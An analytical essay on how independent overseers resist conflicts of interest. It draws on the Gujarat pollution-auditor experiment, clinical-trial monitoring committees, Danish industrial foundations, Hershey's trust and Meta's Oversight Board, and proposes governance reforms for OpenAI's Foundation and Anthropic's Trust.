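Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone more lenient next time. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the factory.

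The old system's rules limited auditors to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator ban those who filed false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost closer to 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% just below it. When engineers measured the same pollutant at the same factories, 59% of readings were over the limit.

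The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers chose about half at random for a new system that lasted two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose its own. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

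Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80% but did not end the cheating. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, with most of the fall among the dirtiest. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

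Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This result is awkward for AI companies, which rely heavily on choosing overseers of good character.

The experiment changed several features at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the features depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

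The problem with the old system was that auditors depended on the factories for work. An overseer can depend on a company in this way without owning any shares in it. Anthropic's trustees don't depend on its managers for work, but the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports partly do, since Anthropic chooses them with the Trust's approval.

Honest reports also changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. An honest review of an AI model is unlikely to achieve as much if the people who receive it cannot stop the release.

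### When people believe their own figures

Accuracy bonuses seem to have worked in Gujarat, but they did not remove the advisers' bias in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's valuation experiment. A likely reason is that an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false and can stop, while the advisers mostly seem to have believed their own valuations.

In another experiment by Moore and colleagues, every adviser earned the same flat fee, plus a bonus for an accurate private valuation. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $16.5 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $11.3 million. The researchers then let the advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the advisers, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

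Professional training did not remove the problem either. The same researchers gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hard cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. Auditors told to imagine working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. This gap appeared even though no real client was paying the auditors and they had good reason to be on their guard. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias".

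The difference is small, but it suggests that overseers' judgment can depend on whom they think they work for, even when no money is involved. Because the Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, trustees could easily see themselves as helping the company succeed. A trustee who sees the public as the client may read the same safety report more sceptically.

Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest, but probably a weak one. After the FDA required more detailed disclosure in 2002, committee members described their ties much more fully, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many had them. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* recounts an experiment by Cain and others in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were higher. Disclosing this incentive could make the problem worse.

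### Boards that watch clinical trials

Data monitoring committees, an idea that dates from the 1960s, review the results of a clinical trial while it is running and can recommend stopping it. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) explains that people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about early signs of trouble. AI companies have the same problem when they evaluate a model they have spent a year building.

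The company that sponsors a clinical trial usually appoints its data monitoring committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance tells sponsors that members "should have no" ties that would let the trial's results significantly affect their finances. The draft also recommends adding a medical ethicist to the committee for especially risky trials. According to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, the draft is not yet in effect.

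In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The committee can see the results for each group, but the company normally cannot. This protects patients, because the committee can notice if too many of those taking the drug are dying. It also protects the trial's credibility, because if the company changes the trial halfway through, nobody can suspect it of reacting to disappointing results it has not seen.

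The committee and the company agree on stopping rules before the results come in. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival and the two groups are the same size. Of the first 100 deaths, about 50 should be in the group taking the drug. Under the rules, the committee might recommend stopping for success if that group has 35 deaths or fewer, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 trials. It might recommend stopping for harm at 60 deaths or more, which would happen by chance about once in 35. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients die if a harmful trial continues.

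Setting numerical limits early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The committee still uses judgment and may stop a trial for a danger nobody expected. But if its members depart from a limit, they must explain why, because they accepted it before they knew which answer would be convenient.

| | Trial monitoring committee | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's SSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial interest | The FDA advises against any | No shares | The Foundation owns about 21% of OpenAI |
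| Who chooses members | The trial's sponsor | Serving trustees | The Foundation's board |
| When it sees results | During the trial, usually before the sponsor | Normally after executives decide | Its chair sees what OpenAI Group's board sees |
| Who sets the limits | Committee and sponsor, before the results | Anthropic, in its scaling policy | OpenAI, but the SSC can be stricter |
| What it can do | Recommend stopping | Replace four directors, and veto some Risk Reports | Halt a release |

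The SSC has more formal power than a trial committee, which can only give advice. But a company that ignores its trial committee must still ask the FDA to approve the drug. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* (2024) notes that after the trial, the FDA can also request the minutes of the committee's open and closed meetings. OpenAI's memorandum with California lets the state enforce the SSC's powers, but it does not require the state to approve each release.

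AI overseers are furthest behind in what they know and when they learn it. A trial committee sees the important results first, while Anthropic's trustees normally get theirs after the decision. Objecting then means asking people to reverse that decision and perhaps cancel a launch. AI companies could not easily hide test results from their own staff, who need them to fix the model, but there is no similar obstacle to showing overseers the results at the same time.

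Stopping rules are also harder to write for AI. A trial committee can count deaths in two groups of patients, while an AI overseer may have to judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Nobody can measure that chance, so no stopping rule can use it directly. A rule can instead set a limit on something testers can count, such as how often a model gives working instructions for a dangerous weapon, and the overseers can agree on that limit before the model exists.

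## Foundations and trusts that control other companies

Nonprofits like the OpenAI Foundation rarely control large companies in the United States, but they control many in northern Europe, especially in Denmark. Researchers call this kind of owner an industrial foundation. Usually a founder has permanently given the foundation the company's shares, and its main task is to keep the company going. Its income comes from the company's dividends, which it can reinvest in the business or give to charity. Bosch, Rolex and Carlsberg all have owners of this kind.

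An industrial foundation has no owners to press it for a bigger payout, and its board members cannot keep the profits. Its stake is therefore institutional, and often very large. The record of industrial foundations is the closest thing to a long trial of OpenAI's design.

### Survival, debt and profit in Denmark

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. Because the foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, the researchers adjusted for size, profit and industry, and also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family businesses. In the table, equity is the part of a company's assets that its owners, rather than lenders, have financed.

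| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All others | Large companies | Family businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Odds of closing or merging into another company in a year | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Managers leaving per 100 companies, in the year after a profit | 7 fewer | 8 fewer | 3 fewer (weak evidence) |

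After a loss, however, foundation-owned companies lost about as many managers as companies in general, and about 7 more per 100 than family businesses did. The data do not show who resigned and who was dismissed, but foundations seem to be patient with managers only while the company makes money.

About 30% of foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because founders often set up the foundation when the company is about 30 years old, and a company that fails young never gets one. But among companies that had reached 30, about 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with 20% of the rest. Founders may also choose this structure for companies that are already strong. Thomsen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of the difference the foundations caused.

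Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the others between 1982 and 1992. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange were at least as efficient as other listed companies, whether efficiency was measured by share returns, accounting profits or Tobin's Q. Economists might have expected foundation-owned companies to be badly run, since nobody can take them over and nobody gets rich by supervising them well.

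In a correction to the 2018 study, Thomsen and his co-authors disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, had helped to fund the project. The grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and nothing suggests that the foundations interfered. The funding is still a possible conflict of interest, as consulting fees are for drug advisers.

If the findings are right, a foundation that wants its company to last may be more careful than an ordinary shareholder. In the example of the $1,000 billion AI company, a release with a 1% risk of disaster gains shareholders $20 billion on average, but an owner devoted to the company's survival might still refuse it. That owner would not have the same reason to refuse a release that endangered strangers but not the company. The study measured debt, survival and turnover of managers, which don't show how a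 company treats people outside it.

The Danish companies' finances also allow them to be cautious. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their growth with their own cash. OpenAI depends on investors, so its Foundation could come to see delay as a greater threat to the company's survival than taking risks.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

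The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the obesity drug Wegovy. The Foundation controls 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2025 the company ousted its chief executive because it was losing its early lead in obesity drugs (Jacobsen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*). The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had once run the company. He joined its board as an observer when the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over (Fortune, 2025).

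By October the Foundation and the board disagreed about who should sit on the board. Helge Lund, the company's chair, said the board wanted to add a few skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The Foundation could outvote all the other shareholders, so Lund and six other directors agreed to leave. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair 24 days after the departures were announced (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The only directors who stayed were the head of the Foundation's investment company and four directors elected by employees.

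OpenAI's nonprofit board also had clear legal authority in November 2023, but it lost within days. The Novo Nordisk Foundation succeeded partly because it sought changes that managers and investors could accept. BioSpace reported that the foundation wanted more aggressive changes to revive the company, under a board that supported Doustdar's restructuring. OpenAI's directors were opposing their chief executive, most of their staff and their largest investor.

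The case shows that a foundation with enough votes can replace a board in weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation could replace a board to stop something profitable. The Foundation used its power because the company was falling behind competitors, and an AI company in that position would be under pressure to release models sooner.

Sørensen now chairs both the company and the foundation that oversees it, though he has said that he will stay for three years at most. Bret Taylor holds the same two roles at OpenAI.

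### Hershey's trustees and the sale they abandoned

In 1918 Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, gave his company's shares to a trust that runs a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about a third of the shares, which carried 77% of the votes and made up more than half of the trust's wealth. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust is exempt from the rules that limit how much of one business a private foundation can own. Lawmakers apparently created its exemption partly with Hershey in mind.

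*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes how the school's dependence on dividends affected the company's managers. After the Second World War, Hershey's successor worried so much about volatile cocoa prices that he rationed chocolate instead of building more factories, and stored an enormous reserve of beans in silos. An institution's financial stake can make managers cautious, but here the caution protected the school's income and did nothing for people outside the school.

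In December 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged the trustees to spread their investments. They decided to sell control of the company, and when the news broke on 25 July 2002, the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and began a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, turned against the plan and won a court order temporarily blocking it.

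Most legal experts expected the trustees to win their appeal, but the trustees did not wait for the ruling. Their chair had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On 17 September they spent ten hours discussing the bids. The chewing gum company Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees rejected every bid by ten votes to seven, and the next day the shares fell to $65. The appeal court then upheld the order.

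Klick and Sitkoff compared these jumps with the ordinary movements of the share price. They estimated that news of the sale raised the company's value by more than 25% and that the cancellation lowered it by almost 12%. In their view, blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. They concluded that the trustees had supervised managers poorly, because good trustees with 77% of the votes would already have made them improve the company.

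The price may also have risen because investors expected a buyer to pay too much, or to save money by combining two companies. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees were giving up money in either case. But some of the savings would probably have come from closing factories, and a share price reflects workers' lost wages only as a lower cost. The estimate therefore measures what the trust's control cost investors, but does not show whether the sale would have been good for everyone.

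The trustees were choosing between more money for their charity and avoiding harm to people outside it, which is close to the choice the OpenAI Foundation would face over a dangerous release. They argued in court that their duty was to the school and that nothing in the trust's founding document made them responsible for the town. Protesters and an elected official forced them to consider the town's interests. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could not use that argument, because their mission covers all of humanity.

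Fisher's part in the affair is also relevant because California's attorney general is the most plausible enforcer of OpenAI's mission-only rule. Klick and Sitkoff argue that attorneys general usually neglect charities because supervising them wins few votes, and that those who intervene may be serving their own careers. Fisher's campaign advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, though he lost the election. An attorney general might win votes by stopping a dangerous AI model, but also by protecting a large local employer from a costly delay.

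Ten trustees left after the failed sale. Pennsylvania also changed its law to require the trustees to prove that such a sale is necessary if the attorney general objects. The trust therefore kept a portfolio that Fisher's own lawyers had called imprudently concentrated. The company still announced plant closures and layoffs in 2007. Its chief executive resigned soon afterwards, and the trust replaced several directors, much as Novo Nordisk's charitable owner changed that company's board when business was disappointing.

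The trustees could not sell most of their shares without giving up control, because the votes came with the shares. The OpenAI Foundation does not face that choice, since its right to appoint directors is separate from its shares.

### Meta's Oversight Board, which owns no shares

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board of outside experts who decide whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. The board has no stake in Meta. The company picked the first few members, who helped choose the others, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Anthropic's Trust began in a similar way.

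A separate trust pays for the Oversight Board's work. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) made this trust responsible for reviewing the board's budget and formally appointing and removing members. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, the trust's terms prevent Meta from taking the money back and allow the trust to spend it only on the board.

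Meta is legally committed to carrying out the board's rulings on individual posts. It does not have to follow the board's wider recommendations, as Dawn reported, but it must respond to them. The board made more than 300 recommendations in five years, and Meta carried out 75% of them, according to Social Media Today. This is a respectable record for an adviser, but the figure counts a small change of wording the same as an expensive change to the product.

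The board's binding power covers decisions about individual posts, each of which earns Meta almost nothing. Meta has the final say on new rules for its billions of users, which could cost it a great deal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a much stronger power, because it can halt the release of a model.

Meta can also reduce the Oversight Board's future funding and workload. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. Anthropic's executives have similar influence over the Trust's veto, which applies only if they rely on a particular argument for releasing a model.

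In May 2026 Paolo Carozza, co-chair of the Oversight Board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would give the board enough money to operate through 2028. Reuters reported that the new funding was $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

The board has remained active since the cuts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that in September 2026 it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. In October its co-chairs published a statement about how Meta had handled Brazil's election and an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content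 linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

This is good evidence that overseers with no shares will criticise the company that pays them. But by then Meta had irrevocably funded the board through 2028, so the board could speak without risking next year's salaries. Its members will have more reason to be polite when that money runs out and they need Meta to pay again.

### How close these cases come to a dangerous release

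The Danish studies were not designed to test whether a foundation would give up billions of dollars to protect strangers, and the dispute at Novo Nordisk was about how to compete.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on harm to outsiders, including people whose faces appear in deepfakes, but its rulings on single posts cost the company very little. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, was willing to give up revenue on principle, but its objection was political and did not concern the safety of the ice cream.

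Foundation-owned companies whose best-selling product turned out to hurt bystanders would provide a better test. If a chemical company's main product had polluted a town's drinking water, for example, researchers could check whether its foundation stopped sales before a regulator or court did, and how much of its own income the foundation gave up.

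## Ways to separate the money from the oversight

Unlike Hershey's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation could sell its shares and keep control of the company. Selling would reduce its financial interest in the releases it oversees.

### Selling the Foundation's shares

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble bursts, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Directors with less money in one company should also find it easier to delay a model.

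How much easier depends on how much they sell. Suppose a foundation with 26% of the $1,000 billion company kept a tenth of those shares and spread the rest across a stock market worth $100,000 billion. As before, an accident would cost other listed companies $3,000 billion. At a 1% risk, release would make the foundation $0.45 billion richer on average, compared with $5.2 billion if it had sold nothing. Yet it would still gain from release at any risk below about 2.4%, only slightly lower than the ordinary shareholder's threshold of 3%. Even if it sold 99% of its shares, the threshold would only fall to about 0.8%. Selling helps mainly by reducing how much money the foundation has at stake in the decision.

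Selling the shares would also be slow. The Foundation's holding of about $260 billion is more than twice what Anthropic's flotation and private share sale raised together. If the Foundation sold a tenth of its remaining shares each year, it would still have 73% of them after three years. Paul Christiano puts the risk of losing control of AI over that period at 15%. The Foundation's directors would also have a new reason to want good news before each sale. They could reduce that incentive by fixing the schedule in advance and letting an outside manager carry it out.

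The most serious cost is the charitable money the Foundation might give up. If it sold half its shares and OpenAI's value then tripled, it would have missed out on $260 billion, less whatever its new investments had earned. People who thought the nonprofit received too little in 2025 would have good reason to complain again. Still, the Foundation gives away about $1 billion a year, so missing some growth would harm its work less than a collapse in the value of its shares.

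Loss of control is a smaller problem. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the Foundation's Class N share would let it control the board even after it sold its whole stake. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other stock that carries a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain still wants OpenAI to confirm that these powers will remain after it goes public.

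Other investors might resent a controlling body that had no money at stake. After the independent board of Ben & Jerry's acted on principle in 2021, Unilever's market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the following months, according to Fortune. OpenAI's investors at least know that the Foundation, which holds a stake, shares the financial cost of its decisions.

### Two bodies instead of one

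A more complete separation would move the Foundation's shares to a second charity with its own directors. The Foundation would keep the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the power to appoint OpenAI Group's board, but would have no endowment to protect.

California did something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable assets went to new, separately governed institutions such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that OpenAI's charity and business, by contrast, are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

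The second charity would still want a high share price, and might complain publicly that a delay had cost medical research billions of dollars. That would be an improvement, because the safety body could answer publicly. At present the same directors must weigh both sides in private, so outsiders cannot see whether the money has influenced them.

The Californian precedent covers only half of the proposal, because those institutions existed to give money away, not to stop an insurer from selling something dangerous. A safety body without shares would also have less standing with investors and need another source of income.

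A broader objection is that the business would still need investors' money, whoever held the charity's shares. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, they all resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest". Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its trustees own no shares, but they know the company has to meet those commitments.

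Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping. Eleven days after she published it, Anthropic announced that it had paused the release of new advanced models. But moving shares from one charity to another would not reduce what either company owes its suppliers, and fear that a company will run out of money can influence overseers who have no financial stake in it.

### Who sits on the safety body

Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Christiano, serve solely on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, judges that this arrangement meets the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

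OpenAI could fill the whole SSC with directors who have no seat on the business's board. They would owe no duty to its investors, and would not have to judge a launch they had already approved at another meeting. They might know less about the company, but they can learn much of what they would miss by attending the business's board meetings as observers. Christiano already has an observer seat on that board, as Stokel-Walker notes, and so does Kolter.

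The committee would still answer to the Foundation's full board. The separate directors would have a majority on that board only if four of the other nine left OpenAI Group's board.

Directors who left OpenAI Group's board to join the committee might also keep other ties to the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Either could move to the committee while his company kept buying from OpenAI. But a rule that excluded everyone who does business with an AI developer would also exclude Kolter, who co-founded a firm that tests AI systems. Stricter rules leave fewer eligible people who can understand the evidence.

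Anthropic's trustees are already separate from its board, but most releases don't need their approval. The corresponding reform would be to give them a veto over any release, whatever argument the executives made for it.

### Paying for oversight from an endowment

A company that pays for its own oversight each year can decide to pay less the next year, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. A single irrevocable gift would prevent this. Suppose an oversight body needs $40 million a year for full-time members, lawyers and its own tests of models. If it spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs an endowment of $1 billion, or about 0.4% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares. The body would have to invest the money outside AI companies, or it would acquire a new stake in them.

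The Foundation could benefit from this kind of support. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive and asked whether its board had its own lawyers.

Secure pay protects lazy overseers as well as brave ones. The Gujarat trial suggests that checking a sample of people's work and paying more for accuracy could partly solve this problem. An oversight body could reward its staff for finding faults that a second team confirmed. But it could not pay an overseer for the accuracy of an estimate that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.2%, because nobody could check the estimate in time.

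A single six-year term would remove an overseer's fear of losing the seat for being difficult. It would also make an idle member harder to replace, so someone independent would need the power to dismiss members for neglect.

### Outside nomination

A scientific academy or a panel of retired judges could draw up a list of qualified candidates and fill each vacancy by lot. This would end executives' influence over who supervises them. In the earlier example, executives' objections raised the average risk that a new trustee would tolerate from 0.55% to 0.65%. Drawing at random from all ten candidates would keep it at 0.55%.

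The nominators would have their own interests, though. Scientists may depend on AI companies for research money, and elected officials may want their country to build powerful AI first. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he fought the sale of Hershey. An outside panel could also choose people who did not share the company's mission or understand its technology.

Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors are unlikely to give outsiders a majority. They might accept one or two outside nominees, who could object to a release but not stop it by themselves. Those objections would have more effect if the public could read them.

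### Publishing decisions and dissents

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public". Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to release the resolution that sets out the SSC's powers. It also calls on the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon, and how directors who sit on both boards have handled conflicts between the two.

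Publishing decisions regularly would cost almost nothing and would improve the incentives of overseers on a fixed salary. An overseer whose name appears beside a decision risks their reputation if it turns out badly. Outsiders would also learn sooner whether overseers ever disagree with management. If the Trust published 20 decisions a year, including those on tests and safeguards, outsiders would have 60 to judge after three years, whereas 60 Risk Reports would take at least 15 years.

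Overseers who know that others will read what they write might settle their disagreements in private and publish a unanimous decision. At a listed company, a dissent could also move the share price within minutes, so every shareholder would have a reason to talk the dissenter out of it. Delaying publication by six months would reduce that pressure, but the model would probably be on sale by then.

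### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic created a large charitable stake that its Trust does not own. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund received 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the following month's offer price. The trustees' own incentives did not change. To that extent, Anthropic has separated the charitable money from the Trust's power to elect most of the board.

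But the directors the Trust elects are now partly responsible for the money. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares Anthropic's announcement with its prospectus, reports that Anthropic wholly owns the Fund and that Anthropic's board decides who receives the grants until it approves another arrangement. The directors therefore oversee both the company's safety and a charity whose wealth rises with the company's share price, much like the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards. In the example, releasing the model with a 1% risk raises the company's value by 2% on average, which would add $1.4 billion to the Fund.

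It is unclear whether shareholders approved the Fund. Anthropic announced it on 18 October "subject to stockholder approval". Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company still needed that approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote. Because it was still a private company, it could have collected shareholders' written consent within days, but neither document records that it did.

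The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price of $83. At that price, another 2% would be worth more than $40 billion. The shares must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. If they had done so on only 80, a safety delay that pushed the price down could postpone or prevent the whole contribution. A director who cared about the Fund's work would feel pressure to avoid such a delay, even though the board can decline to add shares.

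Anthropic contrasts this arrangement with the growing share awards that technology companies often give their executives. It is better than those awards because no director can spend the Fund's money on themselves.

The Fund could still influence the trustees through grants to their employers. Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine run organisations that depend on donations, and a grant of 0.1% of the Fund would be about $70 million. Directors chosen by the Trust would help decide who received it. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it did not rule out gifts to trustees' employers in its announcement. There is no public record of such a gift.

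Anthropic could complete the separation by giving the shares to an independent charity that could not fund any overseer's employer. The Fund's Class N shares have no general vote, but according to Anthropic's prospectus, such shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated owner receives them. The charity would gain some votes, though the founders would keep their 50.1%. Anthropic would lose the freedom to switch between kinds of giving, which was its reason for keeping the Fund inside the company. The charity might also spend the money on causes unrelated to AI.

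### Pay that falls when harm occurs

Overseers could also be made to lose money if a model they approved did serious damage. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Squam Lake Group, a panel of financial economists, proposed that large banks hold back part of their senior managers' pay for several years. This pay would be a fixed sum, which managers would lose if the bank failed or needed a government rescue. Other economists suggested paying bankers partly in their bank's own debt. A lender earns no more when the bank does very well, but loses money if it fails, so debt-like pay gives a banker no reason to gamble on a spectacular profit.

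Held-back pay can affect an overseer's decision if it outweighs what the overseer would gain from the release. It does not have to cover the external harm, which at $10,000 billion would be more than any overseer could pay.

In the example, delay reduces the value of the company's shares by 3%. The table shows how much pay the company would have to hold back to lower a person's financial threshold from 3% to society's 0.27%.

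| Person's shares | Cost of delay to that person | Pay to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $800,000 | $24,000 | $8 million |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $200 billion |

The deferred pay must always be ten times the value of the person's shares, because the external harm is ten times the value of the company. This could work for an outside director with a modest shareholding, although $8 million is a lot to pay a part-time director. It could not work for a founder with $20 billion in shares unless the founder first gave up most of them.

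Holding back any sum from a trustee who owns no shares would give the trustee a reason to refuse every release that carried some risk. At a 0.1% risk, release on average gains society $19 billion and loses a trustee with $5 million held back $5,000. That loss is too small to frighten most people, but it always favors refusal. The trustee would lose nothing if a long delay kept a useful model from people who needed it.

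Deciding when an overseer should lose the money would also be difficult. A bank's failure is easy to recognise, but an AI model could injure thousands of people without ruining its developer. The contract would have to tie the loss of pay to the harm itself, and someone would have to decide whether the model had caused it. An overseer with $8 million at stake would have a strong reason to blame something else or withhold the first reports of harm. Chief executives with large shareholdings were slower to recall dangerous medical devices, and held-back pay could encourage the same behaviour.

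The company could let overseers keep the money if they reported a danger promptly or had voted against the release. Prompt reporting is worth encouraging. But if voting against a release let them keep the money, overseers could vote against every model and rely on colleagues to approve the good ones.
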